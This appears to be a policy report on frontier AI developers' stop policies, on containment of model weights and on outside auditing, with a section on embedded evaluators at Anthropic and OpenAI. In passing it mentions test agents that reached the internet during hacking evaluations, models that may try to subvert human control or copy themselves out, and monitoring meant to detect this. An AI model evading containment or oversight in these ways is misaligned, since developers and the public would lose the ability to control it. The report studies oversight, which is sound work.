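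That might be true of a company whose research and example change how others behave. But the more risk the company creates, the more good influence it needs to justify continuing. A slight influence would be enough at 0.4%, but it would take a large one at 2%. A stop policy applies when the company's own risk is above its tolerance, which is when continuing is hardest to justify. The company also has billions of dollars at stake in this judgement, and every developer can sincerely believe that it is more careful than the others.

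The argument for racing ahead to keep the lead from less responsible people is even weaker when containment is inadequate, because it assumes that they won't steal what the careful company builds. If the chance of theft is 20% per year, the chance of at least one theft in three years is about 49%. Defenders of the argument could reply that a thief gets only one version of the model while the company moves on to better ones. That would preserve the company's lead, but it wouldn't prevent harm if the stolen version were already dangerous enough.

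The change from version 2.2 was also less abrupt than it sounds, because that version's marginal-risk clause already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival had weaker ones. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and to "invest significantly" in persuading the US government to regulate. That exception is now the normal case, and Anthropic has to make a case for safety by itself only if it has a clear lead, which outsiders can't easily measure.

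If SaferAI lowered Anthropic's mark for its stop policy from 50% to 10% because of version 3, Anthropic's overall score would drop by only 1.3 points, to about the same as OpenAI's. The overall score isn't much use for tracking such a promise, since losing the promise would barely change the score.

Anthropic's candour has value, because a company that would not have stopped helps no one by saying that it would. But admitting that a promise was unrealistic doesn't make the risk acceptable. If a developer misses its containment threshold and carries on because its rivals are worse, it has exceeded its risk tolerance for competitive reasons. It should say so explicitly and give its best estimate of by how much.

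### Stopping together

If the problem with one company stopping alone is that others continue, the natural remedy is for several to stop at once. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies may need some way to coordinate, but do not propose a design for one.

In the simplest version, a conditional promise, each company agrees to halt at a given threshold if the others do too. This works if the companies are willing to stop when their rivals do and can trust one another. If each would secretly prefer to be the only one still running, someone has to impose a penalty. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge implies that it would stop if its rivals did, so it should welcome a conditional promise. A company that refuses to make one can't blame only its competitors for its unwillingness to stop.

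The more companies promise to stop, the harder it is to trust that all of them will. If five companies each have a 90% chance of keeping the promise, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five keep it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In practice the decisions wouldn't be independent, since one defection would probably set off others, and even a suspected defection might do so. Each company therefore needs a way to check that the others have stopped, which is difficult when training takes place inside private data centres.

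In the joint Seoul pledge, each company promised to stop at its own thresholds, whatever the others did. A coordinated stop would need a common trigger and standard of proof, or the company with the loosest definitions would be the last to stop. It would also have to include companies that did not sign the pledge, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which also published no framework.

Governments could solve much of this by making the halt compulsory, at least for companies within their borders. That is presumably why Anthropic linked its old exception to lobbying for regulation. But a company that carries on while it waits for a law runs the extra risk during the wait, and it has no control over how long that lasts.

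### OpenAI's two-day stop in July 2026

In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had to decide whether to stop testing, and it had no rule that fit the situation. It took the compromised internal server offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

Measured against the five parts of a stop policy, this halt was improvised. A server breakdown under the load triggered it, rather than a threshold chosen in advance, and it ended when OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about. OpenAI's written promise to halt development did not cover these tests, because it applied only to models at the Critical level and the company did not designate any model as Critical until September.

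SaferAI's wording would have worked well for the restart. It keeps tests halted while proof is missing, so repairing the known holes would not have been enough to resume them on 7 July.

The wording would have helped less with the trigger, because a developer finds out whether a model has crossed a risk threshold by testing it. OpenAI was running these tests to measure how well its models could hack. A developer has to put a model in the sandbox before anyone knows how strong the sandbox needs to be.

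A stop policy can close this gap in two ways. The developer can treat every untested model as if it had already crossed the threshold, which is safe but expensive. Or it can forecast the model's capability from earlier models and the resources spent on training, and apply the trigger to that forecast. In either case, the developer should add a trigger that doesn't depend on capability, so that any sign of a model getting past its barriers halts the tests until someone has shown that the barriers hold.

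## How certification differs from self-reported compliance

When OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July 2026, it judged for itself that its repairs were good enough. A developer can also ask outsiders to examine its containment, and may then describe that containment as "independently tested", "audited" or "certified". These terms can mean very different things, so a reader needs to know who made the statement, what standard they applied, what they could see, and who is accountable if the statement is false.

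### The vocabulary of conformity assessment

The international standard ISO/IEC 17000, from which engineers and regulators take their terms, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that something meets specified requirements. The assessment can apply to a product, a process, an organisation or a claim. The difference matters because a certificate for a company's management procedures does not cover the strength of its locks.

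An assessment is first-party if the provider carries it out, second-party if a customer or other user does, and third-party if the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user. A bank that inspects a developer's security before buying access to a model is a second party. It has good reason to look for faults, but mainly those that affect banks.

An attestation is a formal statement that something meets a set of requirements. It is called a declaration if a company makes it about itself, and certification if a third party makes it. Accreditation is a third party's statement that a certifier is competent and impartial enough for a particular kind of work, and the accreditation body does not examine the AI developer.

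The table applies these terms to containment, along with three others in common use.

| Form | Who makes the statement | Against what standard | On what access | Who answers if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The developer | Usually its own framework | Complete | The developer |
| Internal audit | Employees independent of the people who manage the risk | Company policy | Wide, but management may limit it | The auditors to the board, and the company to everyone else |
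| Commissioned testing | The tester, to its client | A test plan agreed with the developer | Whatever the contract allows | The tester, to its client |
| Third-party verification | An independent body | A particular claim by the developer | Enough evidence to judge the claim, usually including confidential material | The verifier for its opinion, and the developer for the claim |
| Certification | A certification body | A stated standard, within a stated scope and period | Whatever the certification scheme requires | The certification body, which may have to withdraw the certificate and can lose its accreditation |
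| Accreditation | An accreditation body | A standard for certifiers' competence and impartiality | The certifier's staff, records and working methods | The accreditation body, usually to a government or to its peers |

ISO/IEC 17000 also has separate terms for verification, which confirms that a claim is true, and validation, which confirms that a claim is plausible for its intended use. Validation is the better word for forecasts, because nobody can verify that criminals have at most a 5% chance of stealing the weights next year. An outside body can verify that the company has moved the weights to isolated storage, and can validate the risk estimate that the move is meant to support. People in AI policy tend to call both verification, which can make a forecast seem like a confirmed fact.

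Internal auditors work for the company, so to the public their findings are still a self-report. They can still be useful if they report to the board and not to the people whose work they check. Microsoft received the highest mark for internal audit because it subjects its framework to "independent internal audit", although Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the auditors would examine the controls or only check that staff had followed the procedures. Seven of the twelve developers scored 0%. The marks in between are unreliable, because the study lists G42's as 10% in one place in the main text, 25% in two others, and 50% in the appendix.

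According to its framework, Amazon uses a key-management service certified to Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. The certificate is good evidence about that service, but it doesn't cover Amazon's employees, its sandboxes or the rest of its network. Amazon still scored 0% for outside verification of its containment as a whole.

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic referred to "aligning where appropriate" with standards including ISO 42001, which covers AI management. A company that says it aligns with a standard is at most declaring that it complies, and "where appropriate" lets it choose which parts to follow.

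### A private test and a public rating

Suppose a developer pays a security firm to try to steal its model weights, and the firm reports only to the developer. If the developer then announces that outside experts have tested its security, the announcement is a self-report. This holds even if the testers are excellent and have no other ties to the company, because they have not told anyone else that it meets a standard. The announcement would be true even if the testers had reached the weights. They would have no obligation to tell the public, and their contract might forbid it. The test becomes useful evidence for outsiders only when the testers themselves state what they attacked, what counted as success and what happened.

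Industry guidance mostly concerns testing of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes three uses for outside assessors: confirming the developer's work by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning, examining the same claims with their own methods, and supplying expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Developers decide when to involve assessors and how deeply they look. The report does not cover auditing or regulatory compliance, and it postpones matching its terms to established ones.

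Outsiders who fill a gap in the developer's team add little independence, because they are doing the developer's work for it. Outsiders who repeat the developer's test add more, and according to the Frontier Model Forum, this often exposes mistakes in how the developer ran or scored the original. But if the developer attacked only its main storage and forgot a backup, a second team that repeats the attack will miss the backup too. Testers who choose their own methods are more likely to find it.

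SaferAI's ratings are almost the opposite of the private test. SaferAI publishes its grades and the reasons for them, and its reputation depends on them. But its graders saw nothing confidential, so even a grade of 100% could not certify the containment that a framework describes.

SaferAI's ratings also do not certify the frameworks. SaferAI sets no pass mark and does not commit to withdrawing a grade when a company changes its policy. In G42's case, SaferAI is not clearly a third party, because it helped write G42's framework.

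Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, reserve the word "auditing" for rigorous third-party verification and evaluation based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". This definition excludes SaferAI's ratings, and SaferAI would presumably agree, since two of its staff are among the paper's many authors. Brundage and colleagues write that most outside assessments of AI companies still rely on public information and publicly available products. Such information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether someone softened or withheld a bad result.

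### SaferAI's criterion for outside verification

Criterion 3.1.1.3 calls for a structured process, such as a security audit, in which outside experts establish that the containment measures meet the containment threshold. This must happen before the model crosses the risk threshold. The company must also explain how it chooses the experts, what expertise they need and what guarantees their independence.

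The developer in the invented case could satisfy this by committing to hire a firm that has carried out attacks at the level of a well-funded criminal group. It would ask the firm whether such a group has more than a 5% chance per year of stealing the weights, and would wait for the answer before letting any model reach 60% on the hacking test. To keep the firm independent, the developer could adopt measures proposed by Brundage and colleagues. They want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, standard terms that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors.

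The highest score among the twelve developers was 25%, which Anthropic and OpenAI both received. G42, Microsoft and Cohere scored 10%, and the other seven scored zero. Anthropic wrote that it "expect[ed]" its security audits to include independent validation of its threat modelling, but did not promise this. OpenAI required independent security audits for models at its High level but gave no details for the Critical level, where containment matters most.

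Both companies also consult outside experts, but that is different from having them verify compliance. Anthropic promised to "solicit input from external experts" when developing its assessments. OpenAI draws on outside experts for its threat models, which an internal group then approves. For risk models, SaferAI counts a review as independent only if the reviewers are accountable for their opinion of the final version. An adviser who comments on a draft can't fairly be blamed for a final version that ignores the advice, and the company shouldn't be able to use the adviser's name to support it.

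Auditors who sign their opinions may still be incompetent. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an accreditation programme for auditors of AI companies, with different tiers and specialities. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. This body would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Without such a system, a developer that wants to prove its auditor's competence must itself vouch for the auditor, so part of the outside check becomes a self-report again.

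### When verification replaces disclosure

SaferAI uses the mark for outside verification in an unusual way. Let *D* be the mark for description, *P* the mark for proof, and *V* the mark for outside verification. The containment score is

*S* = max(*V*, 0.6*D* + 0.4*P*),

so *V* replaces the weighted average of the other two if it is higher, and otherwise has no effect.

A developer's containment score is the higher of two figures, one for its own documents and one for outside verification. If its documents earn 40% and its verification earns 75%, it scores 75%, the same as if it had published nothing about its measures. If its verification earns only 25% instead, it scores 40%, which is the case for both Anthropic and OpenAI.

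The argument for the rule is that disclosure and outside checks are two ways to hold a company to account. Stelling and colleagues reason that an auditor can do this without firm public commitments, by verifying what the company actually does, which no published framework can show. Brundage and colleagues add that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, and that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and testing laboratories under controlled terms. If SaferAI averaged all three marks instead, a company with a rigorous but confidential audit would lose points for refusing to publish material that would help a thief.

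This is a good argument for giving outside checks a great deal of weight, but a less convincing one for letting them replace disclosure completely. When a company earns 75% through its own documents, readers can look up the passages and decide whether they agree, whereas a 75% earned through verification requires them to trust an examiner they may know very little about.

SaferAI already expects companies to release redacted outside reports on their safeguards against misuse, and could do the same for containment. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full audit report to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators, and a summary or redacted version to everyone else. This public version would include the audit's scope, conclusions, reasoning and level of assurance. If SaferAI required one, much of the objection would disappear.

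Another problem is that weak verification never lowers a grade. A company that allows no outside checks scores zero for verification, but loses no points if it has described its measures well. A verification score of 75% would raise the containment scores of xAI and Naver by 75 points, Anthropic's by 35 and Amazon's by one. So the developer with the longest description has almost no incentive to have anyone check whether it is true.

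The rule also gives too much credit for an outside process. *V* measures the quality of the promised examination, not its result. A developer could promise an excellent audit, fail it and keep its 90%. A more consistent rule would cap outside verification at 50%, as SaferAI does for a company's own process of gathering proof, until the examiners gave a favourable opinion. An unfavourable opinion should limit the whole containment score, however well the company had described its measures.

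### Whether outsiders can report what they find

Readers can trust a favourable opinion only if they know that an unfavourable one would also have reached them. Criterion 3.2.3.2 therefore measures whether companies promise to let outside evaluators write their reports independently, both on a model's capabilities and on its protections. All twelve developers scored 0%.

Companies had little to gain from scoring higher on the promise. It counts for 15% of the marks for transparency about evaluations, which makes up 10% of the monitoring marks. Monitoring is half of risk treatment, and risk treatment is a quarter of the total. A perfect mark would therefore have added less than 0.2 points to a company's overall score.

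A clean report is much stronger evidence if the testers have promised to publish whatever they find. Suppose readers think there is a 50% chance that a sandbox is sound. A test finds a serious flaw 70% of the time if the sandbox is unsound, and raises a false alarm 5% of the time if it is sound. If the testers keep their promise, a clean report should raise readers' confidence to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76%.

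Now suppose the developer quietly hires three teams to work independently and releases only the most favourable report. An unsound sandbox would still produce at least one clean report about 66% of the time, so a clean report should raise confidence only to about 60%. With ten teams, confidence should rise only to 51%, making the report almost worthless even though every word in it might be true. Readers who don't know how many teams the developer hired can't tell which of these figures to use.

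Brundage and colleagues report that when companies let outsiders see confidential information, they usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They also report that companies can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

A company can promise not to interfere with an examination and still protect its secrets and correct mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a formal opportunity to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. For example, a developer could ask the testers to remove the address of a vulnerable server, but not the finding that it was vulnerable. It would also help if the developer announced each examination when it began, because outsiders could then learn something from a missing report.

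### Auditing procedures and auditing results

Even an independent, competent and public audit may not establish whether the weights are safe. Stelling and colleagues distinguish procedural audits, which examine whether the company followed its framework, from substantive audits, which examine whether its protections work or whether it identified and assessed the risks correctly.

In the invented case, a procedural auditor would check that the company tested its model every two months, that two people approved each access to the weights, and that the executive responsible for risk signed the safety case. The company could pass all of these checks even if the safety case overlooked the old backup, which raised the true chance of theft from 4% to 6%. A substantive auditor would look for the backup. Conversely, a company could fail a procedural audit for filing a report a week late, even if the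 delay had no effect on the security of the weights.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy provided for an outside review roughly once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic scored 75% for involving external auditors and 25% for outside verification of its containment. The gap is reasonable, because a reviewer who checks only procedure can't say whether the containment measures are sufficient.

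G42 promised annual external audits "to verify compliance with the Framework", and scored 90% for external auditors but only 10% for verification of containment. Its wording is harder to classify than Anthropic's. If compliance is taken literally, the auditor would have to judge whether attackers really were "highly unlikely" to obtain the weights. An auditor could also read the promise narrowly and check only that G42 had installed the measures on its list. Because G42 doesn't specify which reading it means, the public would learn much less from an announcement that it had passed its annual audit than the 90% score suggests.

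Procedural audits check questions of fact, such as whether two people signed a form, so an auditor can answer with confidence and different auditors should agree. Assessing whether a criminal group could steal the weights requires expert judgement, and a cautious auditor may refuse to give an opinion. A procedural audit can also catch a company that doesn't do what it promised. But it uses the company's own rules as the standard, so its value depends on how good those rules are.

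The public can easily mistake an audit of procedure for an audit of safety. "An independent auditor found that we complied with our safety policy" sounds reassuring about safety, even if the auditor checked only signatures and dates. A certificate has the same weakness if its scope is procedural, which readers can learn only by checking the scope. Scope is separate from thoroughness, which Brundage and colleagues grade with their AI Assurance Levels.

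### When conduct departs from the self-report

Companies don't always do what they say, which is the simplest reason to want an outside check. For example, xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite promising to share evaluation results.

xAI's framework was still a draft at the time, with the final version coming out in August, so the promise was arguably less binding. But its draft status also shows how little a self-report may commit a company to. The company writes the standard, decides when it takes effect, and judges whether it has complied. A certification body would have had to settle the document's status before certifying anything. If the standard required a model card, the body would also have had a reason to suspend or withdraw the certificate when xAI released the model without one.

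The missing model card also had little effect on xAI's ratings. Stelling and colleagues describe the episode but still gave the company 75% for reporting its risks to the public, because they graded frameworks at face value and xAI's framework states clearly which risks it covers.

A company can also make its promises match its practice by changing the promises. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts attack its safeguards. In the August version of its framework, xAI dropped this commitment and said only that it "may" give outside testers or government agencies unredacted versions of its publications. Its marks for outside verification fell, but only because the text had changed. If xAI had kept the promise and never hired any testers, its marks would have been higher.

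Changes in wording can also make it harder to find out who is responsible. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils that would review its decisions, and version 3.0 replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". The same councils may still review the decisions, but if a review goes wrong, an outsider can no longer tell from the framework which body should have caught the mistake.

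Model cards are public, so journalists could notice that Grok 4 had none. Most containment failures are not publicly visible. If xAI's one-line claim to have appropriate security were false, outsiders would probably not find out until someone had stolen the weights.

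## How deep an outside check goes

An auditor of containment needs access inside the company, but the amount of access varies a great deal. An auditor could truthfully call the result an independent audit after three weeks of questioning a model and reading documents that the company picked out, or after years at the company with the right to look at anything.

Miles Brundage, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell such audits apart. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and could expect to do some of the audits the paper calls for. The levels grade the auditor's confidence, so an auditor working at the highest level could conclude with near certainty that a company's security is very poor.

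### The four levels

An AAL-1 audit gives limited assurance about one AI system and takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors use the model much as a customer would, except that they can test several versions, read the model's written reasoning and switch off the safety filters. They also interview key staff, see a little confidential material about the system, and receive written statements from the company about how it trained the model, which they largely take at face value. The audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its paperwork. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The findings reveal little about the rest of the company and soon go out of date.

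An AAL-2 audit, which provides moderate assurance, takes months and covers the company's practices as well as one or more systems. The auditors get partial access to the models' internals, samples of training logs, records of how the company uses its computing power, information on past incidents, and unredacted safety cases. They rerun some of the company's own tests, interview people in several departments, and check that the model they examined is the one customers are using. They base their conclusions mainly on what they have seen for themselves. They might report that they reproduced the company's test results and that it followed its own release rules for a particular launch. But they assume that the areas they sampled are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

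At AAL-3, high assurance, the lead auditor stays for years and may examine any system, process or decision. The auditors have full access to the models' internals, can interview everyone relevant, and review major decisions as the company makes them. Their certifications lapse automatically when something important changes, and someone other than the audited company pays the auditors. They could say that they have seen every major training run and that the company's computing records rule out a hidden one. An audit at this level would expose most concealment. Brundage and colleagues think a very suspicious party would still not rely on it when the stakes are very high, because it depends on the monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent.

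AAL-4, very high assurance, should hold even if a company with large resources is trying to cheat. Several teams with no shared dependencies check the same facts, inspectors arrive unannounced, whistleblowers can earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power, and engineers take sample chips apart to look for tampering. This level is modeled on arms control and could be used to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

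Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers whose systems are within about a year of the state of the art, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest "most advanced" might mean a company that has, in the past year, produced a system within three months of the state of the art. Their very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two higher levels. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

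Many of the obstacles to the higher levels are technical. AAL-3 requires a reliable account of all the computing power a developer uses, so that a secret training run would show up as a gap. It also requires cryptographic records that tie a finished model to the training that produced it, and software that detects changes to a model or its environment. AAL-4 adds logs that nobody can alter without detection, and hardware that can prove what it is running. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-3 very difficult at present and AAL-4 infeasible.

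### One containment claim at four levels

The developer in the invented case claims that a well-funded criminal group has at most a 5% chance per year of stealing its weights. Its safety case put the chance at 4% but omitted an old backup that raised the true figure to 6%. The levels differ in how likely an auditor is to discover this error.

| Level | What the auditor could conclude | What could still be wrong |
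|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The company has a written safety case, and its documents show no glaring gaps | Almost anything about the storage itself |
| AAL-2 | In the places examined, the controls exist and staff follow the rules in the safety case | Copies of the weights in places nobody examined |
| AAL-3 | The safety case covers every known copy, and the auditors would probably notice a new one | Monitoring that an intruder or the company has tampered with |
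| AAL-4 | The same, even if the company has tried to hide copies | Tricks that the designers of the checks have never thought of |

AAL-1 is almost useless for this claim. It mainly tests the model through the customer interface, while a thief who wants the weights goes after the storage. Brundage and colleagues warn about this mismatch. A company can defend its public product well and leave its weight storage exposed, so a favourable report on the product would mislead anyone who took it as a report on the company.

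At AAL-2 the result depends on the sample. Suppose copies of the weights are stored in 20 places, including the forgotten backup, and the auditors examine five at random. They have a 25% chance of picking the backup, and would need to examine 18 places for a 90% chance. These odds are optimistic, because auditors usually draw a sample from the company's own inventory, and a forgotten backup probably isn't on it. The auditors would do better to search storage and network records themselves for copies.

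An AAL-3 auditor has the authority to make that search everywhere and to keep repeating it. AAL-4 mostly adds protection against lies, which may matter less here than for a secret training run. The company doesn't want criminals to steal its weights either, so honest mistakes are probably the greater danger. But a company would have a reason to hide a weakness if it would have to halt its work once the claim was found to be false.

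The 5% remains a forecast at every level. Auditors who know where every copy is and who can open it can still disagree about how likely a criminal gang is to find an employee who will take a bribe.

### Testing before release and reviews of risk reports

Outsiders mostly test AI models shortly before release. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of hacking, deception, laboratory planning and the ability to work alone for long periods. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company named the American and British government institutes among its testers, along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. These testers received early versions of its o3 model as well as the release candidates. Brundage and colleagues report that the two government institutes found safety problems through testing, and that developers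 fixed them before release.

These tests are useful, but they belong at AAL-1 or below. They usually assess a model at one point in time and seldom cover how the company is run. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. That argument is clearly right about the main model in the incident, which OpenAI never meant to release.

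Outsiders have also begun to review companies' reasoning about risk. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models among the first AAL-1 audits. For its 2025 pilot review, METR received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, introduced regular Risk Reports and provided for outside experts to review them in certain circumstances.

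One such review led to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An internal reviewer might have reached the same view without the public learning of it. The review covered only the report's section on AI that automates AI research, so it is not evidence about the security of the models' weights.

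For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed the companies as a whole instead of one release, which is closer to the scope of AAL-2. METR could publish only the confidential information that the companies approved.

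### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, which would let them observe a model during training, follow the decisions about it and talk to staff.

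Anthropic began to do this on 15 October. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six employees' work.

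OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table lists them alongside Anthropic's arrangements with METR and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks.

| Evaluator and host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
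| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with restricted access to staff |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring | Works within one selected run and agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, and no published results on internal-only models |
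| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to the pledge. It has several features of AAL-2, including conversations with staff and access to internal documents. To reach AAL-3, METR would also need access to the model architecture and the authority to examine everything else. Anthropic withholds the architecture because it worries about leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies.

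Deep access gives the evaluator more confidence than it gives the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers advance faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

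OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

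Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work. He also quotes Apollo's terms, under which it can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. That is a real safeguard, though readers learn little from a refusal to confirm an unspecified statement.

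A narrow start is defensible for a pilot, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR's work on monitoring is relevant to whether OpenAI would notice a model trying to escape, but none of OpenAI's four assignments covers theft of the weights. Readers will therefore learn almost nothing from the programme about whether a criminal group could steal them.

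### Whether there are enough auditors

The security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but Krell replies that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

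The main shortage is people who understand both AI and auditing, and training them takes longer than raising money. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, enough for about 70 AAL-2 audits at the lowest cost estimate if it spent the money on nothing else. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor subcontract work to specialists, which should work better for theft than for most AI risks because security firms already know how to break into corporate networks. Six people could also do a good job on one well-defined claim, provided nobody presents the result as an audit of the whole company.

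A shortage of methods may be harder to fix. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled ways to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies also rarely make claims about this risk that anyone could confirm or refute. The objection is strong for the risk that a model might copy itself out, but weaker for theft by criminals, since a tester can at least try to steal the weights. It also makes Anthropic's redactions a bigger problem. In a mature field, readers could rely on the auditor having followed an accepted method, but here they need the evidence to judge whether the method was any good.

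### Whether auditors make theft easier

Every auditor with access is another person a thief can bribe, deceive or hack. METR (2026) describes two attacks on its own systems. In March 2026 attackers stole a key to publicly available models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

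If the hypothetical developer let auditors access the weights from their own offices to check that containment was sufficient, and criminals had a 1.5% chance per year of getting in that way, the developer's estimate would rise from 4% to about 5.5%. The audit itself would then have put the developer over the limit.

Most of this risk comes from the way auditors get access rather than how much they learn. An auditor who works on the company's premises and computers can inspect the storage without being able to copy its contents. Anthropic has given METR's team company hardware, and OpenAI will provide devices on site for Transluce. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. AAL-4 would still be awkward because several independent teams would need deep access, and each team would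 give a thief more people to target.

### Dependence on the audited company

Anthropic will pay Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture also run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The same article reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter against embedding anyone with significant commercial ties of this kind.

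An evaluator that refuses a company's money still depends on the company for access. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for further access. An evaluator that wants to be allowed back has a reason not to be too difficult. According to CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, although Anthropic became more open as the talks went on.

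Transluce responds to refusals by publishing what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can also take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full, unredacted report. This makes a refusal embarrassing for OpenAI, which may often be enough to deter it. But it doesn't help with evidence the evaluator didn't know to request, which is why AAL-3 includes the authority to examine anything.

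### Checks that age

An audit goes out of date just as a developer's own proof does. Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers constantly change their models, filters, tools and permissions. Suppose the invented developer has a 10% chance each month of making a change that matters for containment, such as a new copy of the weights or a new supplier. The arrangement the auditors approved then has a 73% chance of still being in place after three months, and a 28% chance after a year.

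Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with a list of its assumptions and to expire when one of them fails. Automatic monitoring would track the parts that change quickly, a new release or serious incident would trigger a fresh review, and auditors would return periodically to examine things that change slowly, such as governance. Evaluators who stay on site could notice many changes themselves. Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months will each give a snapshot.

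Even a permanent outside team would miss things that the company's own staff see every day. The Frontier Model Forum therefore holds that outside assessment complements rather than replaces a developer's internal processes, and Brundage and colleagues agree. Outside evaluators also depend on the company to act on what anyone finds. An evaluator at OpenAI on 27 June 2026, when its monitoring flagged the hacking tests, could have urged staff to stop them, but only OpenAI could have shut them down.

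## Whether independent certification works in other industries

Outside evaluation of AI developers is too new to have much of a record, so evidence on whether outsiders report more truthfully than the company does has to come from other industries. If an auditor reports worse results than the company, either could be wrong, and someone has to measure the same thing again to find out.

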